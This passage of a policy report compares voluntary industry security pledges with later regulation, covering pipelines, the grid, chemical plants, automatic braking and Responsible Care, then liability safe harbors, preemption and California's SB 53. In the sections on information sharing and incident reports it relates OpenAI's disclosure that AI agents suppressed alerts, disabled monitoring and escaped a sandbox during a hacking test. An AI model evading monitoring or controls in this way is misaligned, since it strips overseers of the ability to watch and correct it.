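The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. Its voluntary guidelines date back to 2002, according to Lawfare. Their recommendations included a security plan with risk assessments, staff training and testing. Unlike the wireless carriers, pipeline operators made no joint pledge, and TSA had no draft rule to shelve. Congress authorized TSA to regulate pipeline security in 2007, but the agency continued to rely on the guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021), GAO reminded senators that it had found weaknesses in TSA's oversight and guidance in 2018 and 2019.

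In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Colonial supplied about 45% of the gasoline and diesel used on the East Coast, according to S&P Global (2021). It shut its pipeline for several days, and drivers lined up for fuel across the Southeast. The attackers had entered through an old remote access account that lacked multifactor authentication. Colonial had also postponed a voluntary TSA security review, a delay its chief executive blamed on the pandemic and an office move.

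TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive before the end of the month. Operators of critical pipelines had to report significant incidents, keep a cybersecurity coordinator available around the clock, and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines, according to Nextgov's *TSA, Transportation Officials Give Insight into New Cybersecurity Mandates for Pipeline Operators* (2021). The last requirement gave the guidelines an unusual legal force, because operators had to identify where they fell short even though they still did not have to follow the guidelines.

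In July a second directive required specific protective measures, but TSA withheld the text because it was sensitive. Operators that TSA did not consider critical remained subject only to the guidelines (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

TSA could move this fast because it used emergency powers dating from 2001. Its 2007 authority would have required public notice and comment, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022). The faster process had drawbacks. Operators complained that the detailed measures did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to specify results rather than methods. Emergency directives are also temporary, so the agency has had to keep renewing them. It proposed permanent rules in November 2024, more than three years after the attack.

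The guidelines were a less useful basis for these rules than the wireless framework had been for the FCC's. TSA used them as a checklist for its first directive, but nearly two decades of voluntary practice had not produced requirements that the agency could simply adopt as binding.

### Electricity

After a blackout in November 1965 cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, Congress considered giving federal regulators authority over the reliability of the grid but did not pass the bill. In 1968 electric utilities formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote operating standards and relied on peer pressure to get members to follow them. By the late 1990s NERC was asking Congress for enforceable standards, because utilities now competed with one another and had less reason to cooperate.

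On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards and had not warned neighboring systems. It recommended above all that Congress make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

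Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards for the electric grid and certifies an organization to write and enforce them. The commission chose NERC, and 83 of NERC's standards became mandatory in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Mandatory cybersecurity standards followed, and the same arrangement governs the grid today.

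This is the strongest evidence that a voluntary program can prepare the way for a rule, since the law took over both the standards and the body that wrote them. It is also strong evidence of delay, since utilities worked under voluntary standards for 39 years, and in the last several years that body was telling Congress the standards needed legal force.

### Chemical plants

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people worried that terrorists would strike a chemical plant. The industry's main trade association responded in 2002 by adding a security code to Responsible Care, its safety program. Members had to assess how vulnerable their plants were and correct the weaknesses they found. But many plants that stored dangerous chemicals belonged to companies that were not members and had not committed to the code.

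Congress authorized federal security rules for chemical plants in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security began the program, known as CFATS, in 2007. No attack on an American plant had forced the change. The statute let the department accept privately written security programs that met the federal requirements. A company could therefore keep much of what it had done under the industry code, but inspectors now checked the result.

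The CFATS program ended in July 2023 when its authorization expired. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill shortly before its recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported in November 2026 that the program was still lapsed, largely because one senator had objected.

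Chemical companies had not campaigned for the federal program to lapse, and Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that industry officials joined lawmakers in warning about it. One reason is that the program did things no company can do alone. Plants had to check staff and some visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which the private sector cannot access. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reported that CISA officials and companies described the loss of these checks as the most significant problem since the program ended.

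High-risk chemical plants now manage their own security risks. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* encourages them to maintain their protections and offers voluntary help, but the agency can no longer inspect them under the program or make them carry out their security plans. GAO found that CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, leaving fewer people to provide that help.

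A voluntary program can therefore come after a rule as well as before one, even if no one decided that promises would work better. This has some relevance to frontier AI, because if Congress turned the Joint Commitment into a statute that expired after several years, a single determined senator might be able to make it voluntary again by blocking its renewal.

### Automatic emergency braking

The carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking is the best example of a promise that companies largely kept. The technology uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all new cars sold in America by 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which helped arrange the pledge, estimated that it would make the technology standard three years sooner than a rule could. The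 agency cited the pledge in 2017 when it denied safety advocates' petition for a mandatory standard.

By the end of 2023, all 20 companies had fitted the systems to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. The slowest companies were somewhat late, but few voluntary programs have a figure that high.

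The pledge required little of each system, though. A car qualified if its system cut its speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In 2021 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to set minimum performance standards, and NHTSA adopted a much more demanding rule in May 2024. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. These gains were still possible eight years after the pledge because a carmaker could meet it with a system that barely slowed a car on the highway.

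The carmakers' trade association sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, calling its requirements practically impossible with available technology, and the court has put the case on hold. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. The agency was concerned that carmakers would be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

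Companies usually pledge to do what they already know how to do. Drivers got basic automatic braking systems quickly through a pledge, but they have had to wait for a rule to get better ones, possibly until 2031.

### The limits of five cases

These programs are well documented partly because something happened to them. GAO seldom reports on a voluntary program that works without incident for 30 years, or on one that companies ignore without a disaster following. If 50 industries had made promises and Congress or an agency had later regulated five of them, a study of those five would make rules look almost inevitable. So these cases cannot show how often promises lead to rules, or how often they make rules unnecessary.

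These cases are also weak evidence that the promises caused the delays. The FCC might have abandoned its 2013 proposal anyway, since carriers had made some reasonable objections to the figures it wanted. TSA left its power unused for 14 years although no one had signed a pledge, which suggests that an agency with other priorities can be slow to act even without industry promises.

The cases show that a regulator can accept voluntary promises and still impose rules later, as the FCC did after six years. Mandatory rules often follow a disaster, but Congress regulated chemical plants without an attack on one, and ordered a braking standard while carmakers were keeping their pledge. The more detailed a voluntary program is, the more of it a regulator can reuse. NERC had dozens of written standards to hand over, while a legislature that wanted to enact the Joint Commitment would have to write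 most of the detail itself.

### A test of Responsible Care

A study comparing companies that joined the Responsible Care program with companies that did not provides better evidence on whether promises change behavior. American chemical makers adopted the program in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its codes covered areas such as pollution prevention and emergency response. The trade association required its members to take part, but it did not publish each company's performance or use outside auditors to check it.

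In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They measured toxic emissions from the reports that facilities must file with the government, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry, so that a large plant would not look dirty just because of its size.

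Companies whose plants polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large, well-known companies. Both members and nonmembers reduced their emissions during the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that the program had sped up its members' progress. If anything, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can join for the reputation and change very little.

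Members differed from other companies from the start, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the program's effect. Nonmembers may also have copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the program's benefit. The study measured pollution, which is only a rough guide to how companies treat security. It also covers the program at its weakest, before the trade association began to require outside certification.

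A later paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), had a more favorable result. It estimated that participation in Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Some security failures also hurt the company itself. Colonial lost several days of business, and a cloud company that lets attackers destroy its customers' files will probably lose those customers. The harm from theft of an AI model falls more on outsiders, so a promise to guard model weights may need outside checks more than a promise to keep a service running.

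## Whether commitments shield companies from regulators, lawsuits and state laws

Keeping a voluntary security commitment does not by itself protect a company from regulators, lawsuits or stricter state laws. Some statutes protect companies that share information with the government or follow a recognized security standard, and federal law sometimes overrides state law, but these protections are usually narrower than they first appear.

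### Information that regulators may not use

A carrier that tells the government how hackers got into its network may give regulators evidence against itself. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 made NIST responsible for supporting voluntary standards that reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and phone networks. When a company gives NIST information for this work, the Act bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using it to regulate anyone (15 U.S.C. § 272).

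Suppose a carrier tells NIST staff who are revising the Cybersecurity Framework that patching its routers takes 60 days. The FCC could not use that remark to penalize the carrier or to set a deadline for its rivals. But section 272 does not change existing reporting duties. If an FCC rule already required carriers to report their patching times, the carrier would still have to report the 60 days, and the FCC could act on the report. The FCC could presumably also act if a former employee told it the same thing.

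Another provision of the 2014 act specifies that the act gives no agency any regulatory authority. An agency with power under another statute can still require a practice that NIST recommends, such as multifactor authentication.

Section 272 offers AI developers little protection. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework under a different statute, so the section's bar does not appear to cover what developers told NIST while it was writing the framework.

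The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is broader. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of an attacker's server or a description of a flaw the attacker is using, and "defensive measures" against such threats. When companies give indicators to federal agencies under the act, no level of government may use them to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through an enforcement action. A similar bar covers indicators that companies share with states.

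The word "lawful" could lead to disputes. If an indicator reveals that a carrier left a flaw unfixed in violation of a state data security law, the state could argue that the carrier's conduct was not lawful, so the bar does not apply. The carrier could answer that enforcement actions nearly always concern conduct the government thinks is unlawful, so the state's reading would leave the bar protecting almost no one. The carrier's argument seems better, but the text does not settle the question.

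An exception also lets agencies with authority specifically over cybersecurity use the indicators to inform their regulations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, could consider reports of attacks on utilities when it decides whether the grid's cybersecurity standards are strict enough. It is less clear whether the exception covers the FCC, because the agency's narrow reading of section 105 of CALEA leaves doubt about how much authority it has over cybersecurity.

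The 2015 act also bars lawsuits against a company for sharing indicators or monitoring its own network, if the company followed the act's procedures. But it does not protect a carrier if a subscriber sues it for leaving open the flaw that let Salt Typhoon steal her call records.

Congress has let the act lapse twice. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not restore it until November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The main statute protecting threat-intelligence sharing was therefore not in force when the telecom associations sent the FCC their October 16 letter, in which carriers promised to share more. The act lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs only to December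 11, 2026.

The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that provision. The Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to start debate failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Indicators that companies share while the act is in force keep their protection if it expires, but a company deciding in late December whether to report an attack can be less sure of that protection.

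Neither statute protects what a company publishes. The Associated Press reported that California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The public benefits from such reports, but California's use of them may make developers' lawyers more wary of publishing them.

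Developers that submit models for review under the June 2026 executive order get safeguards covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Those safeguards help stop a model's details from leaking, but they do not by themselves bar regulators from using those details.

### Protection for following a standard

Some laws reward a company for its security practices even if it tells the government nothing. They differ in how much they give.

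| Law | Who qualifies | Who must prove it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA, section 107 (1994) | Carriers and equipment makers that meet a published industry standard for wiretapping capability | Probably the company | The company counts as complying with CALEA's wiretapping requirements |
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | Businesses of any size that follow a written security program based on a recognized framework | The business | A complete defense to tort claims over a data breach |
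| Federal health care law (2021) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors that have had recognized security practices in place for at least 12 months | The organization | Possibly smaller fines, shorter audits and milder settlement terms |
| Texas Senate Bill 2610 (2025) | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees and a security program suited to their size | The business | No punitive damages after a data breach |

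Section 107 of CALEA is the most generous because the industry writes the standard, and meeting the standard counts as obeying the law. But anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a better one by rule. The telecom industry published its main wiretapping standard in 1997, and the FBI soon asked for nine more capabilities. The FCC required six of them in 1999. A federal appeals court sent four of the six back to the FCC for a better explanation, and the FCC restored them in 2002.

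The carriers' October 2025 letter gives them no protection under section 107, because it is not a technical standard and concerns network security in general. The FCC noted in its 2025 order that the wiretapping requirements include protecting the privacy and security of calls that the police have no authority to intercept. An industry standard can therefore satisfy that requirement, but it cannot satisfy section 105.

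Ohio's defense could completely defeat some negligence suits. Suppose the cloud company follows a security program based on NIST's framework, and attackers copy its customers' Social Security numbers. If the customers sue for negligence in Ohio, the company has a defense. If the attackers destroy the files without copying them, it probably does not, because Ohio defines a data breach as an incident in which someone acquires personal data. The defense also would not cover a customer's suit for breach of a contract that contained the 14-day promise.

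A business must comply with its own program to use the Ohio defense. A company that sets a 14-day patching deadline but regularly takes 45 days may lose its protection. A rival with a 60-day deadline may keep it if 60 days is still reasonable under the framework. Ohio gives companies a reason to write modest programs, much as courts would if they treated a company's internal rules as the standard of care. The legislature avoided one unfairness by providing that the act sets no minimum standard, so a business does not become liable merely because it has no program.

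The health care law leaves more to the regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services must consider an organization's security practices when it sets a fine, but it decides how much weight to give them. It cannot increase a fine because an organization lacks those practices. The practices that count include those NIST develops under section 272, so a hospital that adopts NIST's voluntary framework may pay a smaller fine after a violation. The law does not protect the hospital from lawsuits by its patients.

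In Texas, a business with fewer than 20 employees can qualify for protection from punitive damages with simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while one with 100 or more needs a recognized framework. If a jury would have awarded customers $200,000 for their losses and $500,000 in punitive damages, a qualifying firm still pays the $200,000 but not the $500,000. Punitive damages in Texas generally require fraud, malice or gross negligence, so most firms that lose data would not have faced them anyway.

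These laws give frontier AI developers almost no protection. The leading developers are far too large to qualify under the Texas law, and a stolen model is not personal information under the Ohio law. If an AI model broke into an Ohio hospital and copied patients' records, the hospital might be able to use the defense against its patients, who would then have more reason to sue the developer.

The main criticism of such laws is that companies can qualify for protection through paperwork alone. A company can write a security program that matches the headings of NIST's framework and still be slow to patch its software, just as some firms passed Cyber Essentials after updating only the sampled devices. In 2024, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill similar to Ohio's law because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

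New York's financial regulator declined in 2023 to add a safe harbor to its cybersecurity regulation because it did not think one was necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected that the regulator seemed to assume companies wanted protection for failing to comply. The Chamber argued that companies that can prove they complied with a regulator's program should not also face liability.

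Supporters can answer the paperwork criticism by pointing to the burden of proof. An Ohio business has to show that it followed its program, and a hospital has to show that its practices were in use for a year. Written policies without patching logs to back them up should fail both tests. The laws' wording supports this answer, but each side can hire an expert to argue over whether a program "reasonably conforms" to a flexible framework, and a customer with a small loss may give up before the court reaches that question. There is little evidence either way on whether these laws have reduced break-ins.

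No such law covers the Joint Commitment. That answers a question raised in Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026): at present, a clean audit would not protect a developer from legal action by the government. (The EU does offer something similar, a presumption that companies following certain approved standards comply with the law.)

### When a federal choice blocks state law

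Preemption can protect a company even if no statute rewards it for good conduct. The hard cases arise when a federal agency has decided not to require something that a state wants to require.

In 1992 Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She was wearing her seatbelt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. After losing *State Farm*, the Transportation Department had required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts. Geier's car dated from the first year of the phase-in, when carmakers had to put either one in only 10% of their cars.

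The Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mix of devices. It feared that the public would turn against airbags if every car had to have one at once, and it wanted companies to develop better systems. A state law requiring an airbag in every 1987 car would have defeated that plan.

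In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result, ruling unanimously that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not block a lawsuit over a missing one. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer for not fitting a guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The Court reasoned that the Coast Guard had lacked the evidence to justify one rule for all boats but had not decided that boats were better off without guards, so states remained free to reach their own view.

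Honda won because the lawsuit would have defeated the purpose of a binding regulation. But even a binding regulation that gives companies a choice does not always block a lawsuit. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats. The Court allowed a suit over the death of a passenger who had only a lap belt, because the Transportation Department had permitted the cheaper belt mainly to save money and did not think the choice itself made anyone safer.

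A voluntary pledge alone is weaker than any of these because it is not federal law, and an agency that accepts one has usually just declined to act, as the Coast Guard did.

In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), Arizona's supreme court rejected a preemption defense that relied indirectly on a pledge by carmakers. A mother had sued Fiat Chrysler after a Jeep without automatic emergency braking hit her car and killed her young daughter. The company argued that the suit would obstruct NHTSA's 2017 decision to let the technology spread without a mandate, which the agency had based partly on the pledge. An Arizona appeals court had accepted a similar defense from Nissan in 2019. Courts elsewhere need not follow *Varela*.

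Phone carriers would have an even harder time arguing that the FCC's preference for collaboration blocks state data security laws, because the FCC listed those laws among carriers' remaining duties.

### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

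The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler of EPIC wrote that a president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In joint comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) noted that the order separately asks for legislation to preempt state laws, which would be unnecessary if the president could do it alone. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

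Federal pressure can affect state laws even without a victory in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. Before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The case may not have been the only reason for the change, but companies in Colorado now have fewer duties, even though no court has found that federal law preempted the old ones.

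### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on the statement the order had called for, FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its argument has several steps:

- AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer.
- A company that secretly steers its answers toward some other goal therefore deceives its customers, which section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits.
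- A state law might push a company to do this. Colorado's revised law, for example, could make a developer liable for discrimination by its customers, and the developer might alter its model's answers to avoid that.
- State law gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, so a state law that requires deception is invalid.

The argument's last step would be right if a state actually ordered companies to lie to their customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests how the FTC might stretch the argument to laws that don't go that far. Courts can find that federal law preempts a state law that is an "obstacle" to a federal purpose, and the FTC could argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely by pressuring developers.

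The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by prominently disclosing what its system aims to do, which weakens the claim of a direct conflict. A developer could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and telling its users, though this might be awkward.

Other objections concern the FTC's power. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law or take over the whole field of consumer protection, and every state has its own consumer protection laws. Public Knowledge and its partners add that *Geier* involved a binding regulation, whereas a policy statement is not binding. They compare the proposal to the FCC's 2005 statement of principles for an open internet. The FCC tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, but a federal appeals court threw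 out its order in 2010, observing that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". EPIC (2026) argues that a company that breaks a state AI law is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that obeys it.

Under this theory, the supposed federal duty to be accurate comes from what companies voluntarily say about their own products. The three groups note that the FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". If the theory worked, it would have the odd result that a company's marketing could help to invalidate a state law, and that the conflict might disappear once the company rewrote its website.

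Even if a court accepted the theory, it would have little effect on state security laws, because requiring developers to protect model weights or hire an auditor does not require them to change their models' answers. The statement was still a proposal in late November 2026.

### The June order and the Joint Commitment as a defense

A developer might base a better preemption argument on the June 2026 order. Suppose a state required 90 days of government testing before any powerful model could be sold. The developer could argue that the president deliberately chose a voluntary review of up to 30 days because mandatory review would slow the industry. It could then argue that the state law would defeat that choice, just as Geier's lawsuit would have defeated the airbag plan.

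*Geier* depended on a regulation that the Transportation Department issued under authority from Congress, whereas the June order mainly tells federal officials what to do. An executive order can override state law only if the president has authority over the subject. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court let an order on federal employees' unions limit state libel law, because the president has authority over the federal workforce. No statute gives the president similar authority over when private companies may sell AI models within a state. The order's clause denying any licensing requirement does not support overriding state law either, because it only governs how to read part of the order and does not mention the states.

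The most useful precedent for developers is probably *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which shows that a president's preference for voluntary action can override a state's mandate. California required insurers to disclose the policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton preferred to get German companies to pay claims and open their records voluntarily, and had made an agreement with Germany on that basis. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the president's policy.

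But in *Garamendi* the president was dealing with a foreign government, where presidents have unusual power. The Court later treated the case as part of a narrow line of cases on settling claims with other countries. A developer could stress that frontier AI affects national security and competition with China, but a court would probably still see a state's testing law as ordinary business regulation unless it interfered with something more specific, such as the government's classified tests.

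The Joint Commitment is an even weaker basis for preemption. President Trump signed it, but it rests on no statute and is not an agreement with another country. The signatories also suggested in the text that the steps might one day become law, which weakens a preemption defense. A company could hardly argue that a state defeats the document's purpose by requiring an outside audit. The document mentions shared "standards and best practices," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the companies later write them, a legislature could reward developers for following them, as Ohio does with NIST's framework. Congress could also preempt state laws directly, and several pending bills would do so to some extent.

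As of late November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the December order, the FTC's theory or any AI commitment preempts a state law. A federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people while xAI challenges it, but CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* describes that case as a dispute about free speech. California's case against OpenAI, a signatory of the Joint Commitment, could test a preemption defense, though OpenAI did not raise one in the public response reported by the Associated Press. The defense would be difficult because California is relying on laws that apply to companies of every kind.

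## Laws that make developers follow their own safety frameworks

Besides the general laws behind its lawsuit against OpenAI, California has a statute for frontier AI developers, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In Seoul in 2024, developers had only promised to do this. New York has passed a similar law. The EU and the UK instead give legal weight to written codes that a company may decline to follow if it can justify its alternative.

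### How the method works

Suppose a legislature required cloud storage companies to publish a patching policy and follow it, but set no deadline for patching. One company promises to patch critical flaws within 14 days and takes 30, so the state can fine it. A rival that promises 90 days and takes 80 has obeyed the law, although it left its customers exposed for 50 days longer.

A law like SB 53 makes a broken promise easier to punish. The FTC has to show that a false statement would matter to consumers, and a negligence plaintiff has to show that carelessness caused her harm. Under SB 53, the state mainly has to compare what the company did with what it wrote. Wal-Mart could argue that its manuals required more care than the law did, but a large AI developer in California can't, because SB 53 requires it to follow its own safety framework.

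The method also spares legislators from deciding how to secure a frontier model, which few of them know how to do, and it builds on frameworks that developers had already written. According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

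### California's SB 53

The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act sets no fine for smaller developers that break these rules, because its penalty clause covers only large ones.

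The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A framework therefore doesn't have to cover the risk that a model breaks into one hospital and steals its records, unless the developer could foresee harm above those thresholds.

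A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects. Those most relevant to security are:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the measures it applies to reduce those risks
- the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, by insiders or outsiders
- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the measures
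- the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight
- the internal governance that ensures all this happens.

The requirement that a developer "describe how it approaches" a subject is easy to meet. A developer that promises to encrypt its weights and limit access to 40 named employees meets it, but one that promises only "standard access controls" probably does too. It is also unclear whether a developer must use outside assessors. Another provision requires it to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model, but the developer might simply report that none were. The public may also see little of the section on weights, because a developer can redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

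The act bars any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars a large developer from misleading anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban mentions consumers, so if a developer falsely told the president that it had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, California would not have to show that any customer heard the claim. But unlike the FTC's test for deception, the act excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

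A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the act does not require the justification to be sound. The act also does not settle whether a developer can abandon a safeguard before publishing the change. For example, a developer might drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model without it on March 5 and publish the change on March 31. California could argue that the developer had to follow the version on its website until it posted another. That seems the better reading, since the duty is to comply with a published framework.

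Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that skips one safeguard on three models may have committed one violation or three. The attorney general also has to learn of the violation, which the act makes more likely by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report one. It also lets those employees at large developers report anonymously within the company.

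An injured customer cannot collect the penalties but may be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets people sue over "unlawful" business practices, sometimes even when the statute the company broke gives them no right to sue. The customer must have lost money or property, and can generally recover only what the company took from her. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 can support such a claim.

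Following a framework does not protect a developer from other laws, because SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with the duties those laws impose. A developer that followed a weak framework could still be negligent.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm regardless of what they had promised in their own safety frameworks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

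### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Three of the act's four categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury.

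The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The act excludes tests designed to bring out this deception. KQED reads that exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The state could therefore argue that the fourth category covers agents that disabled monitoring, as OpenAI later reported some had, though it would still have to prove the increase in risk.

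OpenAI has changed its position. In August 2025, it urged California to rely on federal and EU arrangements, which it thought allowed reviews "that a state simply cannot do" (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, a month after the attack, it asked the state to strengthen the act (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) suspected that the request might also hinder competitors.

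California adopted a small part of OpenAI's 2025 idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. A developer that makes this declaration violates state law if it departs from the document. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become binding in California on a developer that chose it.

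### The Midas Project's allegation

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. That framework calls for special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53.

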